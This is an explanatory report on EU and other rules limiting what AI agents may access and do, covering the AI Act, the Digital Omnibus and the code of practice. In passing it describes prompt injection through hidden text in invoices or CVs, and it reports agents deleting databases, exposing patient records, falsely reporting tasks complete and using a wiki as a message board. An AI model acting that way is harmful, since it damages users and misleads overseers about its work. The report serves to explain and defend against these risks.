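# Laws and safeguards that limit what AI systems may access and do: what they cover and where they stop, as of late 2026

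## What AI agents can access, and where law can intervene

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools, with limited human involvement. A tool is any outside software or service that the system can call, such as a browser, a mailbox, a database or a payment service. People and organisations now connect agents to their mail, files, accounts and money, and many laws and safeguards limit what an agent may read and do with that access. A few of these rules are specific to AI. The best known is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Many others are older laws on defective products, personal data, computer break-ins, banks or hospitals, which apply to AI agents because agents now do things that those laws already covered.

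The AI Act does not define the term "agent", as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Descriptions of what an agent is come mostly from engineers and security agencies.

### From language model to agent

Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and produces new text in response to what it receives. A model by itself can only return text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists an agent's parts as the model itself, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

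Software around the model joins these parts in a loop. Suppose a company wants an agent to deal with its supplier invoices:

1. An employee types in the goal, for instance to process this week's invoices.
2. The software sends the model that goal, together with a description of each available tool.
3. The model returns text containing a request in a fixed format, say to search the mailbox for new attachments.
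4. The software carries out the request. Where the mailbox demands a login, the software supplies a credential that the company has stored: a password, or an access token, which is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of one.
5. The software passes the result back to the model, which generates the next request, or a different one if the result shows an error. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a limit that the company has set.

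Nannini and colleagues distinguish an agent from a language model on its own by the agent's use of tools. They list four other features of agents: splitting a goal into sub-tasks, running the intermediate steps without human approval for each, changing things outside the system, and adjusting the plan to the results.

When an agent logs in with a stored credential, the mailbox or bank receives a valid login and may have no sign that software sent it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most do not tell third parties by default that they are AI.

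How long an agent works without human input depends more on its settings than on its tools. Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *How are AI agents used?* that the makers of voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri configured them to ask the user at most steps, while a user can set the coding agent Claude Code to complete many steps from a single prompt. Some systems can also create sub-agents that carry out parts of a task without continuous human intervention, according to the news site TechInformed's report on the joint guidance.

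The products come in several forms. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 12 are chat applications with tools, 5 work mainly through a browser or the user's own device, and 13 are business platforms on which a company builds automated workflows. To enter the index a product needed write access to a computer, the ability to choose between tools, and at least three reliable tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. (Most of the developers publish little about safety.)

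Use of agents is growing fastest in large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures don't measure how much of a company's work agents do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that agent deployment during 2025 was still in single-digit percentages across nearly all business functions. Official statistics on AI of every kind are also lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 18% of US firms used any AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of UK businesses with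 ten or more employees used some AI in June 2026. Programming is still the main use of agents, but no longer the only one. OpenAI released its agent platform Codex in April 2025 for software development, and according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), people now also use it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication.

### Reading and acting

An agent can have access to information without much power to act, or the reverse. Stein sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. All the tools used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that most large developers use to connect their agents to outside services. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from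 27% to 65% of total tool use.

Stein measured use by downloads, so the figure shows what developers installed, not what agents did with it. About 90% of the downloads were for software development, and the trend may look different in other fields, such as accounting. The direction is still clear enough, and it matters because of incidents like those Stein cites, in which agents in live use deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. An agent with only reasoning tools could not have done either, though it could have misled its user.

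Harm from reading consists of exposure. Once a confidential file has reached someone who should not have it, nobody can take it back. Harm from acting varies with the kind of action:

- Writing covers edits, deletions and messages. A person can reverse some of these (a calendar entry, a file with a backup) and not others.
- Paying moves money, sometimes irreversibly, as with cryptocurrency.
- Running code is the broadest power, since a program can do nearly anything that the account it runs under can do.
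- Delegating hands part of the task to another agent, perhaps with some of the access as well.

What an agent reads can also change what it does. The model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence an attacker hides in a web page or an email can steer what the model produces next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Stein observes that an agent is more likely to encounter such text if it can access the open web, and that it can carry out the attacker's instruction only if it has tools to act. An agent that can both read email from strangers and send email is therefore riskier than two agents that can each do only one of these.

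### Permissions and least privilege

A permission is a technical grant that lets a system read certain data or take certain actions. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the Google login, or a code tool with an access token. A dedicated tool is limited to the functions its designers built, while a browser with the user's full login can go wherever the user could.

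Least privilege is the security principle that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. The invoice agent needs to read the mailbox where invoices arrive, look up purchase orders and prepare payments. It doesn't need to read the rest of the company's mail, change a supplier's bank details or release money. A company that follows the principle grants the first three permissions, withholds the others, and has an employee release each payment. If a forged invoice arrives with a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's account number, the model may well generate the request, but the payment system will reject it.

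The refusal works because it happens outside the model. If the company instead wrote "never change bank details" into the agent's instructions, the model would process that rule as text alongside the forged invoice, and might follow the invoice. Nannini and colleagues therefore want developers to enforce minimal privileges outside the generative model.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, law professor Desai and computer scientist Riedl (2026) argue that agents are ordinary software that reaches other services through application programming interfaces, fixed sets of requests that a service will accept. A human assistant can ignore a limit and face the consequences afterwards, but software that sends a request outside the interface gets an error. Desai and Riedl consider this constraint arguably stronger than the discipline that law exerts on people. Their argument holds best for narrow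 tools. An agent that controls a browser or a mouse uses pages made for human visitors, where its limits are those of the logged-in person. Stein finds that general-purpose tools of this sort drove the rise in action tools.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program, whose needs an administrator can list in advance, because an agent's behaviour may change as it gathers information. An agent resolving a dispute with a supplier may need the contract on Monday and three years of payment records on Tuesday. Granting access to all of it at the start violates least privilege, and asking an employee to approve each request uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST sought comment on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), about controls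 for agents as they access data, tools and applications. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, and whether an agent's identity should persist or exist only for a specific task. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the joint guidance, lists privilege escalation, in which a system gains more access than its owner granted, among the new risks from agents.

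Even well-designed permissions limit only the kinds of action an AI agent can take, not how well it carries them out. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Later, in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The agent had to set prices and order stock to do its job, so withholding those permissions would have ended the experiment. A price floor or a list of approved goods might have helped.

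Technical permission is separate from authorisation, which is legal permission to enter a computer system or to act for another person. Desai and Riedl give the example of a human assistant whose employer says only that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. Under the US common law of agency, this is authorised if the assistant reasonably believed that the employer had consented to it, which is probably the case given the urgency. A company card with a $200 limit would have let the purchase through whether or not it was urgent. An agent can also have technical permission without authorisation, as when it holds a working password for a system that its user has no right to enter.

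### Five points at which law can attach

Existing laws that limit AI access apply to five kinds of objects, people or events, and the invoice agent involves all five.

The law can intervene first at the model. A developer trains it before anyone connects it to a mailbox, so duties at this point mostly concern the model's capabilities and how the developer tests, secures and documents it. Such duties reach many products through a few companies, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. But the company that trained the model usually has no say in whether the invoice agent can release payments.

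The product built on the model comes next. It includes the software loop, the tools that come with it and the default settings. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act regulates a general-purpose AI model (one able to do a wide range of tasks and to go into many products) separately from the system built on it. A different company may be responsible for each. The Act calls such a company a provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or commissions its development, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

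The organisation that uses the agent decides which mailbox to connect, whose login to store and who checks the payments. Under the AI Act, this organisation is the deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in the course of professional activity. A company can be both provider and deployer, for example when it builds an agent for its own staff.

Data-protection law applies to personal data whether a clerk or an AI agent opens the file. Invoices contain names, addresses and sometimes the bank details of individuals, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation governs how the company handles them.

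Other laws regulate actions, such as making a payment, breaking into a computer or turning down a job applicant, so two agents with the same model and nearly the same software can fall under quite different rules. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that ranks job candidates falls into the AI Act's high-risk category, one that answers customers' questions mainly has to meet transparency duties, and one that gives investment advice comes under financial-markets law. They conclude that an agent's legal position in the EU depends on the field it works in, the external actions it performs and the people whose rights those actions affect, and depends little on its internal design. They advise providers to start with an inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons.

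Different companies are often responsible at these points, and each has only some of the facts. If the invoice agent pays a forged bill, the fault may lie in how the model responded to hidden text, in a careless default setting, or in a permission that the user's company should have withheld. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

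### Kinds of rule and their force

The rules also differ in who can enforce them.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | Legislatures, or agencies with power from a legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and courts; under some laws also the people harmed | The EU AI Act |
| Official guidance | Regulators and other public agencies | Nobody directly; a regulator can enforce only the law behind it | The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners |
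| Technical standard | Standards bodies, with much industry involvement | Parties to a contract that requires it; regulators, where a law makes it binding | The European standards in preparation for the AI Act |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, alone or jointly | Mainly the company itself; a consumer-protection agency, if the promise misled customers | A developer's published safety policy |

Several bodies can share enforcement of a single statute. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI Act splits this work between the European Commission's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each member state.

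In practice the categories depend on each other. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies are turning these into specifications that engineers can follow. Companies may meet the requirements in other ways, but once the EU has formally adopted a standard, those that follow it are legally presumed to comply. Nannini and colleagues report that most of the main standards were still working drafts in early 2026, with completion due in the last quarter of the year. The content of the Act's requirements does not depend on that timetable. Signing the code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but the code sets out in detail how providers can meet binding duties.

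Guidance can also carry weight in court. No agency can fine a company merely for ignoring the joint advice on agents from six national security agencies. But if the company's agent causes damage and the injured party sues for negligence, a judge may well consider that advice when deciding what reasonable care required.

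## The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems in use

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as products, in much the same way as related EU safety laws regulate toys, radio equipment and pressure vessels. The provider checks the product against legal requirements before selling it, declares that it complies, and answers to market surveillance authorities afterwards. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the top level, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others, and sets almost no rules for the rest.

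The Act's heavy duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. It exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that may adapt after deployment, and that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues show that agents meet every part of this definition. Some agents ask for confirmation at each step while others never ask, they adapt by accumulating memory and responding to feedback, and they can use tools to change their environments. The Act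 does not cover a script that only follows a programmer's fixed rules, because such a script does not infer anything.

Counting the systems in an agent is harder. Suppose a company sells a coordinating agent that hands work to three specialist sub-agents, for retrieval, coding and email. Nannini and colleagues think this could be one system or four, depending on whether the sub-agents reach the market separately. If there are four, each might need its own assessment.

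### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans certain practices for AI systems of every risk class. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's AI Office considers two of the eight, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, "particularly relevant" to agents. Both apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 therefore probably allows a shopping agent to recommend an overpriced phone, but not to deceive a person with dementia into emptying a savings account.

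The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks them by selling a system for that purpose. It also breaks them if its system can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training or output filters. In practice, this requires safeguards in any general assistant that can produce images. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to make such material.

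Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. As of early 2026, no authority had announced an enforcement action under the Act. Article 5 sets few limits on what data or accounts a system may access, apart from its ban on scraping facial images.

### The high-risk test

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as a medical device. An agent that suggests diagnoses from patients' notes would usually qualify. The Omnibus narrowed this rule. Software that only assists users, automates work or adds convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery now falls mainly under its own sector law.

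A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private services and public benefits, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The annex lists particular uses within each area. For employment, these include recruitment, task allocation, performance monitoring and dismissal. A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception never covers systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a shorter form.

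The breadth of an agent's permissions plays no part in either route.

### One architecture, two sets of duties

Nannini and colleagues map nine common types of agent to the laws each triggers. Two of these types share the same basic design but lead to very different duties.

| | Recruitment agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical actions | Screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews, drafts rejection emails | Writes and tests code, commits it to a repository, deploys it to a test environment |
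| Connected systems | Applicant database, calendar, email | Code repository, terminal, cloud infrastructure |
| Class under the AI Act | High-risk (employment) | Not high-risk |
| Duties under the AI Act | The full high-risk set, plus disclosure | Disclosure |
| Main other EU law | GDPR, including its rules on automated decisions | Cyber Resilience Act, if sold as software with a network connection |

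The coding agent has far more technical power because it can run code, while the recruitment agent mostly reads files and sends messages. The coding agent still carries lighter duties because the Act classifies systems by the people their decisions affect. A job applicant did not choose the recruitment agent and may never learn why it ranked them low, whereas a developer using a coding agent can usually inspect the code and undo a change.

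This makes sense where the danger is an unfair decision, but less so where the danger comes from access itself, as when agents deleted working databases. Such agents would normally be outside the high-risk class.

### Duties on high-risk systems

The recruitment agent's provider will have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems from December 2027. Those on risk management, logging, oversight and security most directly affect what the agent may do.

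Article 9 requires a risk-management process that continues throughout the system's life and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues argue that, for agents, this includes specifying which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's confirmation. A provider might let the recruitment agent book interviews by itself but have a recruiter approve every rejection.

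Article 12 requires automatic logs. Logging a single tool call is easy, but in a longer chain of actions, an investigator would also need to know why the agent dropped one plan for another, or which earlier result led to a later action. Nannini and colleagues find that none of the agent frameworks they consider records this. The agent's own account is not enough either. They cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported that a task was complete when the system's state showed it was not.

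Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, and intervene or stop it. The Act does not require human approval of every action. The measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a review afterwards may be enough for a calendar entry but may not be for a payment or an email to an outsider, which cannot be undone. Nannini and colleagues expect irreversible actions to need confirmation beforehand wherever the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. They also report the legal scholar Fink's objection that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no person in that position could have prevented. For example, a recruiter who has to approve 300 rejections in an afternoon may be unable to catch the wrong ones.

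Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to alter how the system behaves. It does not mention permissions, but Nannini and colleagues derive least privilege from it. They reason that hidden text in a CV, for example, is an outsider's attempt to alter an agent's behaviour, and that only limits outside the model can reliably contain such an attempt. They also think an agent should never exceed the access rights of the person who gave it the task, and should ideally receive a credential only for the action it is about to perform. The inference is sound, though a market surveillance authority might accept other measures. This reading of Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to a general rule on what an agent may access, and it covers only high-risk systems.

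The provider assesses the system against these requirements before selling it. Among Annex III systems, an outside body takes part only for biometric systems, and the provider assesses all the others on its own.

Article 26 sets duties for deployers, in this case the employer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the agent, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before using the agent at work, it must inform affected staff and their representatives, and it must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. The duty to follow instructions could strongly affect what the agent may access. If the instructions allow the agent only to read the applicant database, an employer that also lets it edit records is arguably in breach.

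### Disclosure

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers both the coding agent and the recruitment agent. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Synthetic text, images, audio and video must carry a machine-readable mark, and deployers must label deepfakes. The Commission issued guidelines on these duties on 20 July, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code to help them comply, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

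With a chatbot, the person to inform under Article 50 is the user, but an agent may also write to suppliers, post in public or change someone else's account. Nannini and colleagues argue that the duty to inform extends to everyone whose rights or interests the agent's actions affect. The wording of Article 50 only partly supports this. A supplier who exchanges emails with an agent interacts with it directly, but a customer whose delivery address the agent changes through a software interface does not, so Article 50 probably doesn't require telling the customer. Even if the duty covers only direct interaction, many products would have to change, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed did not identify themselves to third parties by default.

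### General assistants and changes of purpose

A personal assistant that reads its user's mail, manages a calendar, books travel and summarises documents has very wide access, but Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 will not apply to it because none of these purposes is on the Annex III list. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, will cover some assistants from December 2027, though perhaps not those that run purely as a web service. It protects products against attack but cannot require that an agent cause no harm in normal operation. Nannini and colleagues find that no EU law imposes that requirement in advance on agents outside the high-risk class.

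A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. This is difficult for makers of general agent platforms, who cannot know what customers will do with them. Nannini and colleagues think a maker can either exclude high-risk uses in both its contracts and its software, or build the platform to the high-risk standard from the start. They doubt that a general disclaimer would satisfy a regulator if the platform's tools make high-risk uses trivially easy.

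Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. For example, a small firm that connects a general assistant to its mailbox and tells it to rank 200 job applicants would go from being a deployer to being a provider. It would then have to meet the Act's requirements for providers on risk management, logging, documentation and assessment.

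Under the Omnibus, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These duties don't apply if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many makers of general assistants will presumably add such a sentence to their terms. A firm that ignores it would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. That should discourage large companies with legal departments, but a small firm may never find out that it has become a provider.

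Outside tools raise a similar problem. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its tools and services, except for most open-source ones. When an agent finds a new tool while running, its provider has no such agreement with the tool's operator. Nannini and colleagues conclude that these operators are almost entirely outside the Act's categories.

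### Behaviour that changes in use

Product law assumes that a product stays roughly as it was when the provider assessed it. Article 3(23) therefore defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system changed in this way needs a new assessment.

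Nannini and colleagues apply this to three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change. Choosing among documented tools, or using information from the current session, is not a modification if the provider tested for it. Retraining the model on data from its use may well be one, unless the provider planned it in advance. The hardest case is drift, where behaviour shifts without anyone changing the software. A recruitment agent with a long-term memory might record which candidates the recruiter accepted and, over several months, come to favour graduates of two universities. No single day's change would count as a modification, but by the end the provider's original bias tests would be of little use.

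Testing everything beforehand is not possible either. An agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can combine them in up to *kⁿ* ways. Twenty tools and five steps give 3.2 million sequences, not counting variation in the data.

The paper concludes that providers cannot at present lawfully sell high-risk agents with untraceable drift in the EU, because a provider that cannot detect a change cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging. When the paper was written in April 2026, those requirements were due to apply from August. The Omnibus has since moved them to December 2027 at the earliest, so the conclusion does not describe the law as of December 2026. Until the requirements apply, the AI Act does not stop anyone from selling such an agent for recruitment, though data-protection and discrimination law still apply.

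The argument is strong for the period after that date, but it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". The Act allows an agent's answers to vary, provided the variation stays within what the provider assessed. A provider can make drift traceable by keeping dated copies of the agent's memory, tool list and settings, and by regularly comparing its behaviour with the original tests. Nannini and colleagues recommend this but acknowledge that validated methods for evaluating agents hardly exist yet, so it is uncertain how much drift such comparisons would catch. Because most providers assess their own systems, a non-compliant agent could reach the market and stay there until an authority investigates.

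### The Digital Omnibus and what applies now

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Its version tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other aids to compliance, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator. That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing on the law's timetable, gives these main dates:

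| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties; broader enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions; marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
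| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The postponement covers Articles 25 and 26 as well as the technical requirements. Article 4, on staff training, has applied to all providers and deployers since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

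The Omnibus also changed who enforces the Act. The AI Office now has sole authority over the provider of an agent if the same company or group developed the underlying model, and over AI built into very large online platforms. It can order access to a system, inspect business premises, and impose daily penalties for non-compliance. National authorities supervise the remaining providers, most deployers, and certain fields excepted from the AI Office's authority, including critical infrastructure and the systems of financial institutions. The AI Office can therefore supervise an agent sold by the model's developer while a national authority supervises an independent firm's agent that runs on the same model.

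### Standards, guidance and the case for delay

The Commission requested European standards for high-risk systems, known as harmonised standards, in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when all the others were still in development. These include the standards that matter most for limiting what agents do, which cover risk management, logging and oversight, and cybersecurity. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are being written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

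As of April 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance on agents and described its own thinking as "only preliminary", Nannini and colleagues report. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on the high-risk test. A draft of them appeared before the Omnibus became law, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. Guidelines on substantial modification, which providers of agents probably need most, have no deadline.

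Parliament and the Council justify the delay mainly by this lack of support. In the Omnibus they argue that compliance had become more expensive than expected because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were set up slowly, and that starting in August 2026 would have raised costs without good reason. This argument is strongest for small providers. Without a standard, a company with ten employees has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity means and risks a fine if it gets this wrong, though fixed dates at least let it plan.

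The delay may achieve less for agents. Nannini and colleagues point out that the standards being prepared do not cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers while running. A provider that waits for the standards will still have to solve these problems alone in December 2027. The standards are also optional, so companies could have complied without them. The delay also leaves people whom AI systems assess for jobs, loans or school places without the Act's protections for another 16 months.

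A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the exemption extends to further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems for private employers have no deadline. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could rank applicants for years without its provider ever having to meet Articles 9 to 15. If the agent's behaviour drifts in that time, the provider can argue that the design has not changed.

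## The EU's duties on makers of general-purpose models

Chapter V of the AI Act places separate duties on the company that trains the model inside an agent. These duties don't depend on the high-risk test, so they also cover the models behind general assistants that fall outside the high-risk rules. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone them. Chapter V does not regulate which mailbox or bank account an agent may open.

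### Which models count

Chapter V of the AI Act covers only general-purpose AI models, so it would not cover a model that only detects tumours in scans. The definition in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider that sells its model in the EU has the same duties wherever it is based.

All providers must document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The documentation for those companies must explain the model's capabilities and limits, and how it can interact with outside software. A firm building an invoice agent needs this information to decide which actions to leave to the model.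 Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The systemic-risk tier

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the risk must stem from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and must be able to spread through products built on the model. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

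A developer can estimate this number before training ends, which makes the rule easy to apply. But the number measures the computation used in training, not what the model can do once connected to tools. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the model's size, its training data and its number of business users. They also include test results, taking into account the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to", so a fairly small model could enter the tier if it performed very well as an agent. The criterion on tools may be hard to apply, because another company often attaches the tools after the model is on sale. The Commission mentions no designation in its notice on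 the start of enforcement, and it is unclear whether it has ever designated a model on these grounds.

### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties: to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties.

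The Act lets providers rely on this voluntary code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist. It reserves the presumption of conformity for those standards, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code creates one.

A signatory to the code must always assess four risks from its model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the model's capabilities and likely uses. Several of the risk sources listed in the code are typical of agents, such as learning during use and collusion with other AI systems. The list also includes the ability to automate AI research (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

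The signatory then runs tests, which the code requires to draw out what the model can do in practice, including with tools. The programming model, for example, pursues a goal over many steps in a realistic software environment. A model that cannot describe a security flaw when asked may still find one if it can run code and read the error messages. Outside evaluators also take part. The signatory combines the test results with risk scenarios, estimates of harm, incident reports and user feedback.

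The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers of risk that it defines and links to capabilities, with a safety margin for uncertainty and later improvements in the model. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, the signatory must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Possible safeguards include filtering the training data, releasing the model in stages, and limiting who can use it. Some safeguards may directly limit an agent's actions, though Gardhouse and colleagues describe these as still emerging.

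The duty to secure the model matters because a thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that developers must prevent both people and AI from stealing a model.

Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, a signatory has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The public cannot easily check whether companies meet these deadlines. On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when it received the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht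 KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X, which offers the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign. It must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

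### Models used only inside the developer's organisation

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. An internal agent may have access to source code and the computers that train the company's next model. California's law on frontier models expressly covers internal use, but the AI Act does not mention it. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act covers such use.

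Pistillo finds several arguments that the Act applies to internal deployment. Article 2 covers providers that put an AI system into service in the Union, and the definition of "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. The Act also covers deployers located in the Union and systems whose output people use there. He concludes that internal deployment arguably triggers the Act unless the developer built and uses the system solely for scientific research and development. Testing before internal deployment would remain outside the Act.

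This argument is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them. The rule on own use concerns systems, while Chapter V applies to models that a provider places on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

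Location matters too, because the definition refers to own use "in the Union". There is therefore a fairly strong case that the law covers an unreleased model that ranks job applicants at a developer's Paris office, but a weak case that it covers one that only assists researchers in San Francisco, even if the San Francisco model is far more capable and has wider access.

The rules are clearer for a model that the developer intends to sell. Signatories to the code assess risks throughout the model's life, including development before release, and may continue to develop or use it only if the risks are acceptable. Their reports to the AI Office must describe how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

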